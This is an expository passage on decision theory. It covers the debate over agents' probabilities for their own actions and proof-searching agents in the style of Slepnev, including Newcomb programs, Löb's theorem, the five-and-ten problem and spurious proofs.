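Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change Anna's probability for swimming. She agrees to the price and the payment without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it, so she gets no extra reason to swim or to stay in. Suppose her probability for swimming is 0.3 and the bet pays $10 if she swims. At a price of $3, she expects to break even whether she buys or sells. At any other price, one side has an expected loss, and if she judges the agreement by its worse side, she refuses. She therefore accepts only $3, and we can infer her probability from that price. Rabinowicz admits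 that people are very rarely completely unsure which side of a bet they will get. Under Levi's own rule for choosing in this kind of uncertainty, she would refuse even at $3, because she could still lose money.

### Levi's argument and his correction

In Levi's version of the betting argument, the bet and the action are a single choice. Suppose someone offers Anna a bet that costs $9.99 and pays $10 if she reads. She can take or decline the bet, and she can read or not read, so she has four options.

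| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | $10.01 | $10.00 |
| Swims | −$3.99 | $6.00 |

Her best option is to take the bet and read. The same is true at any price below $10, so if she has a betting rate for reading, it is 1. If that is also her probability, she is certain that she will read, and by the weak thesis, swimming is no longer one of her options. The same reasoning would eliminate the worse action from every choice. Principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out, because only the rational options would be left. Levi thinks this would make the principles pointless, so he rejects the assumption that Anna has act probabilities of this kind.

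Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he is not sure that he will change lanes. Similarly, Anna's willingness to bet and read does not show what she would pay for the bet considered by itself, which is what a betting rate measures.

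Levi answers that Anna controls both the betting and the reading. If she chooses to bet and read, she has no reason to doubt that she will read. She could consider the bet by itself if reading were something that might or might not happen to her, but then she would not be deliberating about whether to read. This seems right about the four-option case. However, it means that the betting rate of 1 reflects her control over the result, and Rabinowicz can reply that such a rate does not measure belief.

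Levi also says that Rabinowicz had misdescribed his view. Rabinowicz had written that Levi and Spohn wanted to show that agents cannot have betting rates for their options "on pain of contradiction or incoherence". Levi replies that an agent can coherently have probabilities for its options. A problem arises only if we add that the agent uses these probabilities to calculate expected values, and that principles of choice must sometimes rule out an option. He claims that act probabilities are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He does not blame Rabinowicz for the misreading, because his own earlier statements of the argument had not made the link between probabilities and betting rates explicit.

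With this correction, the strong thesis is a recommendation to leave act probabilities out of decision theory. How good the recommendation is depends on whether these probabilities have a use.

### Whether act probabilities have a use

Spohn had also given a shorter argument that does not mention bets. The agent "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". Anna prefers reading because it is worth $10 and swimming is worth $6. Learning that she was 30 per cent likely to swim would make no difference.

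An evidential agent does not use act probabilities to compare its actions, as the previous section explained. The same holds for causal decision theory as James Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, sets it out. The value of an action *A* is

U(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × *u*(*A*, *K*)

where the sum runs over dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis *K* is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. For Bob, there is one for each way of connecting the pipes. The formula contains the probability of each hypothesis but not the probability of *A*.

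Joyce had already defended act probabilities in 2002, in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*. He argued that causal decision theory does not force agents to predict their own acts. He also agreed with Spohn that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thought beliefs about one's own acts help explain how decisions lead to actions.

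In Joyce's account, which builds on David Velleman's work, a decision involves a belief that makes itself true. As Anna notices more advantages of reading, she becomes more confident that she will decide to read, and when she is certain, she has decided. Her confidence is good evidence that she will decide to read because it helps bring that decision about, whereas most beliefs formed this way would be wishful thinking. She is therefore free to disregard earlier evidence about what she was likely to do, such as how she spent her last ten evenings. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, uses this freedom to argue that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and that evidential decision theory gets them wrong.

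Rabinowicz has three answers to Spohn. First, even if Anna has no use for an act probability, she may have had one before she started deliberating, and starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against it. Second, the probability may save her time, because she can give less thought to an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. Third, in some decisions, the agent's leaning towards an action changes how good the action looks. Spohn replied in private correspondence that decision theory is not a theory of the process of deliberation.

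That reply about saving time is reasonable, but it is less convincing when an agent's leaning towards an action is evidence about what the action would cause, as in a case by Andy Egan that Joyce analyses. A man has a gun aimed at King Alfred. If he kills the king, a golden age follows (worth 10). If he shoots and misses, the king has him tortured (−10). If he does not shoot, nothing changes (0). Thirty per cent of people like him have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, so 70 per cent of those with it shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it.

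His initial probability of shooting is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. The probability that he has the lesion is 0.21/0.28 = 0.75 if he shoots and 0.09/0.72 = 0.125 if he does not.

| The man's belief about what he will do | Probability of the lesion | Causal value of shooting | Value of not shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 per cent likely to shoot | 0.3 | 4 | 0 |
| Certain to shoot | 0.75 | −5 | 0 |
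| Certain not to shoot | 0.125 | 7.5 | 0 |

At first, shooting looks better to the man. Noticing this makes him more inclined to shoot, which is evidence that he has the lesion and would miss. If he decides not to shoot, he has reason to think he would have hit the king. Egan presented the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory because he thought the theory implies that the man should shoot, and he considered shooting irrational.

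Joyce replies that the theory tells the man how to rank his actions at each moment, but he should not act on the ranking until he has used all his evidence, including his own leanings, about what his actions would cause. He reaches a stable state only when the probability of the lesion is one half. Both actions then have a value of 0, and he can rationally do either.

The act probability at that point depends on what the man keeps fixed while his leanings change. He can keep the probability of the lesion given each action at 0.75 and 0.125, which puts the probability of shooting at 0.6. Or he can keep the probability of shooting with and without the lesion at 0.7 and 0.1, which puts it at 0.4. Joyce is inclined towards the second option, which keeps the effects of the lesion fixed, but says he has no principled argument against the first. In either case, the act probability is useful because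 it helps determine the probability of the lesion, although it does not appear in the formula for expected utility.

### Gaps and transparency

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), argues that agents can have probabilities for their own options and that these have many uses. While we deliberate, we are uncertain what we will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. If agents lost these probabilities whenever they deliberated, their beliefs would have gaps throughout. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq while he deliberates, he can't have one for her worrying either. Hájek thinks such gaps would cause trouble for the ratio formula for conditional probability, for decision theory, and for conditionalisation, the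 Bayesian rule for updating beliefs on new evidence.

He also thinks it would be strange for an agent to know less than other people about what it will do. Suppose someone learns a great deal about a person who faces a decision, predicts what that person will choose, and then discovers that he is that person. On the strong thesis, he can no longer hold that prediction once he begins to deliberate, even though he has lost no evidence.

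Liu and Price reply in a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), that gaps are ordinary. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking about it. Reporting her confidence as 75 per cent would be misleading, but she has not yet reached another figure. Any agent that takes time to revise its beliefs will have periods like this. The comparison makes gaps seem less alarming, but Marple's gap has an obvious cause in the new evidence, while Anna may have learned nothing new when she starts choosing between the pool and her book.

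Liu and Price find a deeper reason in what philosophers call the transparency of one's own mind. If someone asks me whether I believed yesterday that it would rain, I try to remember what I thought, but if they ask whether I believe it is raining now, I look out of the window. The philosopher Richard Moran explains this by distinguishing two ways people can know their own minds. They can gather evidence about themselves, as they would about another person, or they can make up their minds. People ordinarily know their present beliefs in the second way, and Moran thinks the same is true of their present actions.

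In an example from the same paper, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to have toast today. The guest answers the first question by deciding. While he is still deciding, the second question amounts to the same request for a decision. Even if his phone could predict his order from his past purchases, Liu and Price hold that this would not give the guest himself an act probability, because the phone is not responsible for his decision. They accept that someone who counted the guest and his phone as a single agent could say that this agent had one.

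For this reason, Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts Anna's growing intention to read as a belief, whereas Ramsey would not. But Joyce agrees that earlier evidence about her behaviour need not constrain it, and Liu and Price consider this the important point. Their argument explains why the guest settles what he will do by thinking about toast rather than about himself. It does not show that he has forgotten how often he orders toast, or that this information could never help him.

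### Predictions about difficult actions

Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, agrees that Hájek has refuted most of the arguments for the strong thesis, but thinks he has missed why anyone would want to believe it. She thinks Hájek's examples, such as choosing a wine, are too easy, and takes a harder one from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, but she has kept only 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she seems to be ignoring her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to train.

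Vavova compares her with a runner who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker who cares only about results should offer the same odds on both women. But the first woman would be mistaken to regard her training as the second regards the lottery, because whether she trains is up to her. Treating it as a matter of luck might also make her more likely to fail.

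Vavova holds that deliberation complicates prediction without eliminating it, and she does not conclude that the first woman has no probability of finishing. Predictions about oneself can be useful in deliberation. For example, a smoker who knows how hard it is to quit can arrange for support and avoid trying during a stressful month. Vavova suggests two ways to describe the woman's state of mind but works out neither in detail. The woman might be more confident of success than the statistics warrant, which would violate the principle that one's confidence should match the known chances. Or she might accept the 30 per cent figure but hold it less firmly than she would in a lottery.

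A defender of the strong thesis could accept most of this. According to Rabinowicz, Levi counts an action as an option only if the agent is certain of doing it if they choose to. By that standard, starting training is an option for the woman now, but finishing the marathon is not. She can estimate that she has a 30 per cent chance of finishing if she starts training, without giving any probability to starting. This doesn't tell her how to make a sincere resolution, which was Vavova's main concern.

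### Consequences for the action-outcome mapping

That estimate is a conditional probability, which is usually defined as a ratio with the action's probability as the denominator. If an agent has no probabilities for its own actions, this ratio is undefined for every action it is considering, not just for those with probability zero.

One solution, due to Popper, is to treat conditional probability as primitive. Ramsey took the same view and, as Liu and Price report, thought one could have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* "without a definite degree of belief in *p*". Hájek has also defended primitive conditional probabilities, though he rejects the strong thesis.

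Rabinowicz explains that an agent with gaps in its probabilities can still be consistent, provided the gaps can be filled in a way that obeys the ordinary rules of probability, including the ratio formula wherever the action's probability is above zero. Evidential decision theory can then do without act probabilities. Richard Jeffrey's original version could not, because it derived a probability for every proposition, including those about acts, from the agent's preferences.

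An agent that has no act probabilities must also be careful not to have too many conditional ones. Suppose it believes that the million is in the box with probability 0.9 if it takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. Suppose it also believes that it will take one box with probability 0.9 if the million is there and 0.1 if it is not. Writing *q* for the probability of taking one box and *r* for the probability of the million, we get

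*r* = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

*q* = 0.9*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*)

The only solution is *q* = *r* = 0.5, so the agent has an act probability after all.

Levi uses this connection to argue that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's reliability to be the probability that people choose a given option when the predictor has predicted it. To evaluate its actions, the agent instead needs the probability of each prediction given its choice. It can derive this from the predictor's reliability only if it also has a probability for each prediction, and that would give it a probability for its own choice. However, the versions of the problem in the previous sections specify how accurate the predictor is given each choice. If the agent can use those figures without deriving them from other probabilities, it doesn't need the step Levi objects to.

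Another solution is to replace conditional probabilities with causal hypotheses. In Leonard Savage's decision theory, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and the agent assigns probabilities only to the states. Bonanno's Bob treats the possible plumbing arrangements as the states, which works well because he gives each arrangement the same probability whichever tap he turns.

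An agent without probabilities for his own actions cannot always compare their expected utilities. The man aiming at King Alfred can treat the lesion as a state of the world, but its probability is 0.75 times his probability of shooting plus 0.125 times his probability of not shooting. Without those act probabilities, he has no probability for the lesion and can't work out whether shooting has a higher expected utility than refraining. The causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem also has no probability for the million, but doesn't need one because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether or not the million is there.

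The covariance between action and utility, *p*(1 − *p*)*D*, is also undefined for an agent without act probabilities, because the agent has no *p*. *D* is still defined if the agent has primitive conditional probabilities. An observer who knows only the statistics about the lesion can calculate both *D* and the covariance. The observer expects a utility of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 if the man shoots and 0 if he does not, so *D* is −5. With a 0.28 probability of shooting, the covariance is 0.28 × 0.72 × (−5), or about −1.

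If Joyce and Hájek are right, the man can calculate the covariance himself, and the ratio formula applies to every action he gives some chance of taking. But the formula also requires the probability of the action and the outcome together, which the action's probability does not determine. An agent that gives a probability of 0.5 to taking one box and 0.5 to the million could give the two together any probability from 0 to 0.5, so its conditional probability for the million given one box could be anything from 0 to 1.

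## Proving what each action would yield

An agent can also prove what its actions would lead to. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a program that chooses this way. The program assigns no probabilities, so it never has to divide by a probability of zero. It also has complete information about its situation, including its own source code, so any ignorance of its own choice cannot come from a missing fact.

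### The world as a program

Slepnev represents the world as a program, world(), that takes no input and returns a number, which is the agent's utility. The agent is another program, agent(), which also takes no input and returns a number that stands for an action. When world() runs, it calls agent() to get the agent's action. Both programs are deterministic, and agent() has the source code of both. (A program can contain a full description of its own code through a technique called quining.) The task is to write agent() so that world() returns as large a number as possible, for many different worlds that the programmer has not seen.

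Here is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, in slightly longer code than Slepnev's. Returning 1 means taking only the opaque box, and returning 2 means taking both.

```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    if prediction == 1:
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    action = agent()
    if action == 1:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

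The predictor runs the agent's program in the first call to agent(). The next four lines fill the opaque box. The second call is the agent's actual choice, and the last four lines calculate its winnings.

If agent() returns 1, the prediction is 1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000, the second call also returns 1, and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the prediction is 2, the opaque box is empty, and world() returns 1,000. These calculations assume only that agent() returns the same number each time world() calls it. A causal decision theorist would also want to consider an agent that takes both boxes and finds the million, but that would require the first call to return 1 and the second to return 2.

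### The search for proofs

The agent does a mechanical version of the same reasoning. It checks every possible proof up to a fixed maximum length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. (Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express facts about programs because one can encode a program as a number.) The agent keeps the theorems of the form

agent()==A implies world()==U

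where A is one of its actions and U is a utility. When the search is over, it finds the theorem with the largest U and returns that theorem's A. In Newcomb's problem, it easily proves "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000", so it returns 1 and gets the million.

The agent() program can finish because it checks proofs about world() and itself without running either program. If it ran world() to find out what world() does, world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and so on forever. There are finitely many proofs below the maximum length, but the number is still enormous, and Slepnev calls the method completely impractical. He wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider alternatives to what it will do. He suggests that the agent could return a random action or zero if the search finds no theorem of the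 right form.

### One outcome for each action

"Implies" here is the material conditional. Since agent() returns 1, "agent()==2 implies world()==1000" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000000000" are both true. An agent that relied on any true statement of this kind might take both boxes in the hope of a billion dollars. Slepnev's agent relies only on statements it has proved, and it does not prove the billion-dollar statement as long as the formal system is consistent, meaning that the system never proves both a statement and its negation.

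The agent has a proof that action 1 yields 1,000,000, so it would return 2 only if it also had a proof that action 2 yields at least that much. But it already has a proof that action 2 yields 1,000. If it returned 2, the premise of both theorems about action 2 would be true, and world() would have to return two different numbers, which is impossible. So the agent returns 1. In general, the theorem with the largest utility has to be right, because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it. Slepnev calls this reason "very weird" and suggests reading his explanation more than once.

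The argument about the untaken action is different, and one of Slepnev's readers set it out in a comment. Imagine that the agent, which returns 1, had proved both of these:

agent()==2 implies world()==1000

agent()==2 implies world()==2000

Since world() returns only one number, the two theorems imply that "agent()==2" leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines would prove "agent()==2 implies world()==1000000000". The search would find that proof, and the agent would return 2. But the agent actually returns 1, so it cannot have proved both theorems. Therefore, each action the agent considers has at most one provable outcome, even though all but one of the premises are false.

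This argument requires a maximum proof length well above the lengths of the two conflicting proofs. Otherwise, the longer proof that combines them might exceed the limit, and the agent would miss the contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant proofs are short, so a generous limit easily allows for the combined proof.

An action's only provable outcome may still be the wrong one. Another reader pointed out that the argument shows only that the theorem the agent acts on is correct. It does not show that world() would have returned 1,000 if the agent had taken both boxes, and the reader doubted that this claim has a clear meaning outside the algorithm. The 1,000 is trustworthy here because it comes from tracing the code, but an agent might also prove a spurious conditional, which is provable only because the agent does not take the action.

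Both arguments also depend on the agent acting on what it proves. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the same kind of search to evaluate the options of a different program, which always returns Low. The options High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic easily proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. The search may therefore pick Med as the best option. This creates no contradiction, because the program returns Low whichever option the search picks.

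### Finding out what depends on the choice

In the Newcomb program above, world() calls agent() by name, so it is easy to see where the agent's choice comes in. Some readers asked why the agent needed proofs. It could replace each call to agent() with 1 and run world(), do the same with 2, and choose the number that gave the better result.

Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives an example in which this shortcut fails. Slepnev's algorithm was a formal version of an idea of Nesov's, and Nesov's example changes one line of the Newcomb program:

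```
    prediction = agent2()
```

Here, agent2() is the predictor's own program. The agent knows that agent2() returns the same number as agent(), but the two programs may have nothing else in common. If the agent replaces agent() with a constant, it now changes its own choice but not the prediction. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better whatever agent2() returns, as it does to a causal decision theorist, so the agent takes both. Since agent2() also returns 2, the agent gets $1,000. An agent that searches for proofs can use the fact that the two programs return the same number to derive the same two theorems as before, and it takes one box.

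In a third version of the program, Nesov gives world() an explicit input for the agent's action, while the prediction still comes from agent2(). The problem is the same, but the input can make it seem that the action affects the result only through that input. He recommends replacing the input with agent() again and working out from scratch what depends on the choice. In a comment on Slepnev's post, he describes a world that calls agent1() and agent2(), while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). The world never calls agent3(), so the agent has to prove that all three programs return the same number.

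Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent can influence the result through any part of the world whose behaviour provably depends on its decision. An engineer usually starts with a variable to adjust and a formula for its effects, but Nesov's agent has to find both, which is most of its work.

Soares and Fallenstein see the same advantage in proof search and illustrate it with a blackmail case. A researcher has the agent's source code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the agent would pay. Their version of the algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first option that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. The best outcome is losing nothing. The agent refuses to pay because refusing provably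 leads to that outcome, whereas the researcher would foresee a payment and release the virus. No programmer had to tell the agent that its decision would affect what the researcher found in its code.

### Moral arguments

With the predictor's program in place, Nesov's agent proves that the world program returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if agent() returns 2. Nesov calls such a statement a moral argument for returning 1, because proving it justifies the agent in returning 1. Once the agent acts, the half of the statement with a true premise determines the result, and the other half is true only because its premise is false.

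The step from the moral argument to the action is part of the agent's program, not a theorem. One of Slepnev's readers proposed making it a theorem by adding an axiom that if one action implies a higher utility than another, the agent does not take the second. A reply showed that the resulting system is inconsistent. Together, the axiom and the two halves of the moral argument imply that the agent does not return 2. This makes "agent()==2 implies world()==1000000000" provable, because its premise is false. A billion is more than the million implied by returning 1, so the axiom also implies that the agent does not return 1.

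Nesov argues that an agent can control a world program even though the program has no input and its code already determines its output. The agent usually cannot work out either this output or its own decision in advance, but it can make a statement about its decision true by acting on it, and what the program returns follows from that. For an agent that takes one box, the world in which it takes both and gets $1,000 is logically impossible. That world looks like a consistent alternative only because the agent cannot prove which of its actions is impossible.

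### What the agent cannot prove

The agent's code determines that it will return 1, and this can be proved in Peano arithmetic. One could prove it by recording every step that agent() takes. But those steps include the whole search, so that proof would be longer than any the search can reach.

The agent cannot learn its own choice by repeating the one-paragraph argument that it must return 1. That argument assumes that the formal system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

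In a discussion with Nesov, the commenter Will Sawin gives another, direct reason why the agent cannot foresee its choice. Suppose the agent proved "agent()==1" before finishing its search. It could then prove that it does not return 2, and therefore that returning 2 implies a billion dollars. It would then return 2, so the system would have proved something false. A consistent agent can prove what it will do only at the very end of its search, if at all.

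Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, include an example that does not depend on the limit on proof length. Someone offers an agent chocolate. The agent says yes if Peano arithmetic proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, and otherwise says no. If saying yes does lead to chocolate, the proof is trivial, so the agent says yes.

Now suppose the agent gets chocolate only for saying no. "If the agent says yes, it gets chocolate" is then equivalent to "the agent says no". So the agent says yes exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it says no. If there were such a proof, the agent would say yes, and Peano arithmetic could prove that as well, which would make it inconsistent. Assuming it is consistent, there is no such proof, so the agent says no and gets its chocolate. But however long it searched, it could never prove that it would say no. (When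 there are several actions to compare and no limit on length, Slepnev's later *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* adds the chicken rule, by which the agent at once takes any action it proves it will not take.)

Slepnev's 2010 agent lacks a proof of which number it will return. It assigns no probabilities to its actions, so the dispute over act probabilities does not affect it. Bonanno had to assume that a deliberating agent thinks it might take any of its actions. The corresponding condition for Slepnev's agent is that it cannot prove that it won't take a given action while it still has time to act on the proof. This follows from the consistency of its axioms and the way it acts on what it proves.

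The agent gets the outcomes of its actions, 1,000,000 and 1,000, from the code of world(), not from the lack of a proof. Without access to that code, it would be just as unable to predict its own action, but it would have no outcomes to compare.

### Agents that search for proofs about each other

Slepnev expects his algorithm to work only on problems he calls "fair", in which the result depends on the number agent() returns and not on how agent() computes it. If world() could inspect the agent's code or count its steps, it could penalise any particular method, and no agent could do well in every world.

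Slepnev places the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma outside this class. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In an earlier post, *AI cooperation in practice*, he considers two programs that can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof that they will both return the same answer, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, though the reasoning looks circular, because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement.

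*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) has since verified results about such programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One result is that no opponent can exploit DupocBot, a program that cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. This holds because everything DupocBot's formal system proves is true. The paper also uses Löb's theorem to settle several problems that Critch and colleagues left open in 2022, and refutes one of their examples.

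Programs like these have a built-in rule for cooperating and do not compare utilities. In the comments on his later post, Slepnev explains why it is hard to get the same result from an agent that compares utilities. For the Löb argument to work, the agent would have to prove that, if it finds a proof that both players choose alike, it will cooperate. But it might then also prove that defecting yields more, and it could rule this out only by assuming that its formal system is consistent. Because it cannot prove that consistency, it cannot establish that it will cooperate, for the same reason that it cannot foresee its choice in Newcomb's problem.

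Being good at proofs can also be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe another of Slepnev's games, in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number he wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that his opponent is a very powerful predictor writes 9. The proof-searching agent predicts this and writes 1, the best reply to 9.

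### Wei Dai's mathematical intuition

Slepnev's search supplies a step missing from Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, published a year earlier. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks what would follow if a decision algorithm S returned the output Y when given an input X. Any program that calls S with that input will receive Y. The choice can also affect programs that never call S, since they may call a different subroutine that always gives the same answer, such as Nesov's agent2(), or one that gives only the first bit of it.

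Dai treats the universe as a program, or as a list of programs if the agent is unsure which one it lives in. Let *E* be a complete history of how all of them run. For each possible output *Y*, the algorithm needs a probability distribution over these histories, *P*<sub>Y</sub>. It then returns the output with the highest value of

Σ *P*<sub>Y</sub>(*E*) × *U*(*E*)

where *U*(*E*) is the utility of the history and the sum runs over all histories. Dai does not say how to calculate *P*<sub>Y</sub>. He assumes that the algorithm has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies it, and he calls uncertainty about mathematics an open problem.

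Slepnev's search can replace this subroutine when proofs are available. A theorem that action A implies utility U plays the same role as a distribution that gives U a probability of 1. But when the search finds no proof, it provides no probabilities at all. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is a problem in any world that involves chance, and wherever the formal system is too weak to supply the proofs.

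Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem gets the agent's choice wrong if a certain digit of pi is 7, and that the digit is too far along for the agent's proof search to determine. A person would give the digit a one in ten chance of being 7, and so value taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Slepnev's agent could not prove an outcome for either action.

One of Slepnev's readers suggested letting the agent add an unproved assumption, such as "the digit is not 7", to each theorem and giving less weight to longer assumptions. Slepnev replied that the assumption could simply be "false", which is very short and implies any utility. Slepnev's slides still list uncertainty about mathematical facts as further work.

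Even a subroutine that never gave a high probability to a false statement could mislead the agent. In an example from the comments on Slepnev's post, the world returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and otherwise returns 5. The subroutine gives a probability of 99 per cent to each of two statements, "agent()==1 implies world()==1" and "agent()==2 implies world()==5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, but the first is true only because the agent did not return 1.

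## What goes wrong when the agent can predict itself

Slepnev's proof-searching agent does well partly because it cannot predict its own choice in time to act on the prediction. Small changes to the program remove that protection. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. A program that makes no logical errors can take the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing.

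### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its world as two short programs, which look like this in the notation of the previous section:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5

def agent():
    search for proofs, with x and y from {0, 5, 10}, of
      "(agent()==5 implies world()==x) and
       (agent()==10 implies world()==y)"
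    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

An agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives the amount it picks. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If the search is long enough, it always finds such a proof, even though the $10 pays more.

The reason is Löb's theorem, published in 1955, which also explains why Slepnev's two programs cooperate. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

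The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", and we add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can then prove that the original one does not prove P. But adding "P is false" to a system that does not prove P cannot create a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Since "P is false" leads to a contradiction, the original system proves P.

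In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "agent()==5 implies world()==5, and agent()==10 implies world()==0". The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search is long enough to find a proof of P.
3. P ranks the $5 above the $10, so the agent returns 5.
4. The world then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
5. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as a material conditional.
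6. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
7. These steps rely only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out as well. It proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
8. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
9. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Each of these steps is correct, and P is true. The second half of P is a spurious conditional, which is provable only because the agent does not take the $10. The agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that conditional. A longer search would not help, since it would find the same proof.

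The same method does not show that the agent takes the $10. Even if the agent could prove that the $5 pays 0 and the $10 pays 10, it would still take the $5 if it also found a proof favouring the $5. To rule that out, the formal system would have to prove its own consistency. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default.

Slepnev's 2010 program would take the $10 here. It can easily prove from the world's code that taking the $10 yields 10. As the previous section explained, it cannot also prove a different outcome for the same action. The agent in the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, looks only for a reason to take the $5.

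### Knowing the order of the search

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out how much an agent has to know about itself to run into this problem. For each action, his agent goes through a list of possible utilities and keeps the first one it can prove would follow from the action. It then takes the action whose kept utility is highest. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a statement has a proof.

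To illustrate his general result, suppose the list for the $10 begins with 0 and the list for the $5 begins with 5. If the agent could prove that it does not take the $10, every conditional about taking the $10 would be provable, and it would keep the first utility on that list, 0. It would keep 5 for the $5, so it would take the $5. So "the agent does not take the $10" would be true if it were provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. If the list for the $10 begins with 10 instead, the agent keeps 10 at once and takes the $10.

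The agent can reason this way only because it knows the order of its lists. To get from "there is a proof that the $10 pays 0" to "I will act on that proof", it must know that it checks 0 before 10. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that searches for proofs.

### Valid proofs from a bad source

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten such agents. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) then gave an example in which the agent gets its proof from another program. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10. The agent checks the proof and, if it is a valid proof that some action is best, takes that action. Otherwise, the agent chooses by its own method.

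The other program looks for a proof of one statement, that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. If there is such a proof, the agent receives it, finds it valid and takes action 1. This makes the statement true, because the agent gets 5 and the claim about the other actions holds vacuously when it takes none of them. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10 even though it checked the proof.

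Nesov commented that the supplier differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring natural proofs, and he compared this to motivated scepticism. But the problem can arise without a maliciously designed supplier. Suppose the world must do a long calculation before paying the 10. A natural proof that action 2 pays 10 has to follow that calculation, so it is long too. The spurious proof can skip the calculation because it shows that the agent never reaches that part of the program. A search that begins with short proofs may therefore find the spurious one first. If the calculation led to a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent might correctly take action 1, but for the same bad reason.

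### True beliefs that mislead

A module that supplies an agent's beliefs can mislead the agent even if its statements pass a check against the facts. In the example at the end of the previous section, action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the module gives the agent the belief that action 1 yields only 1. Read as a material conditional, that belief becomes true once the agent takes action 2. The commenter who invented the example, in the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, had once thought that one could score such modules by how much probability they gave to false statements.

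Here is how this module compares with two others, which are added for illustration.

| Belief about action 1 | Belief about action 2 | Agent takes | Agent gets | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays 1 | pays 5 | action 2 | 5 | none |
| pays 1,000 | pays 5 | action 1 | 1,000 | none |
| pays 2,000 | pays 5 | action 1 | 1,000 | action 1 pays 2,000 |

The score would penalise only the third module, which led the agent to the right action, while the first module has a perfect score even though it lost the agent 995. An agent that overestimates an action takes it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underestimates an action may never take it, and its belief then remains true as a material conditional.

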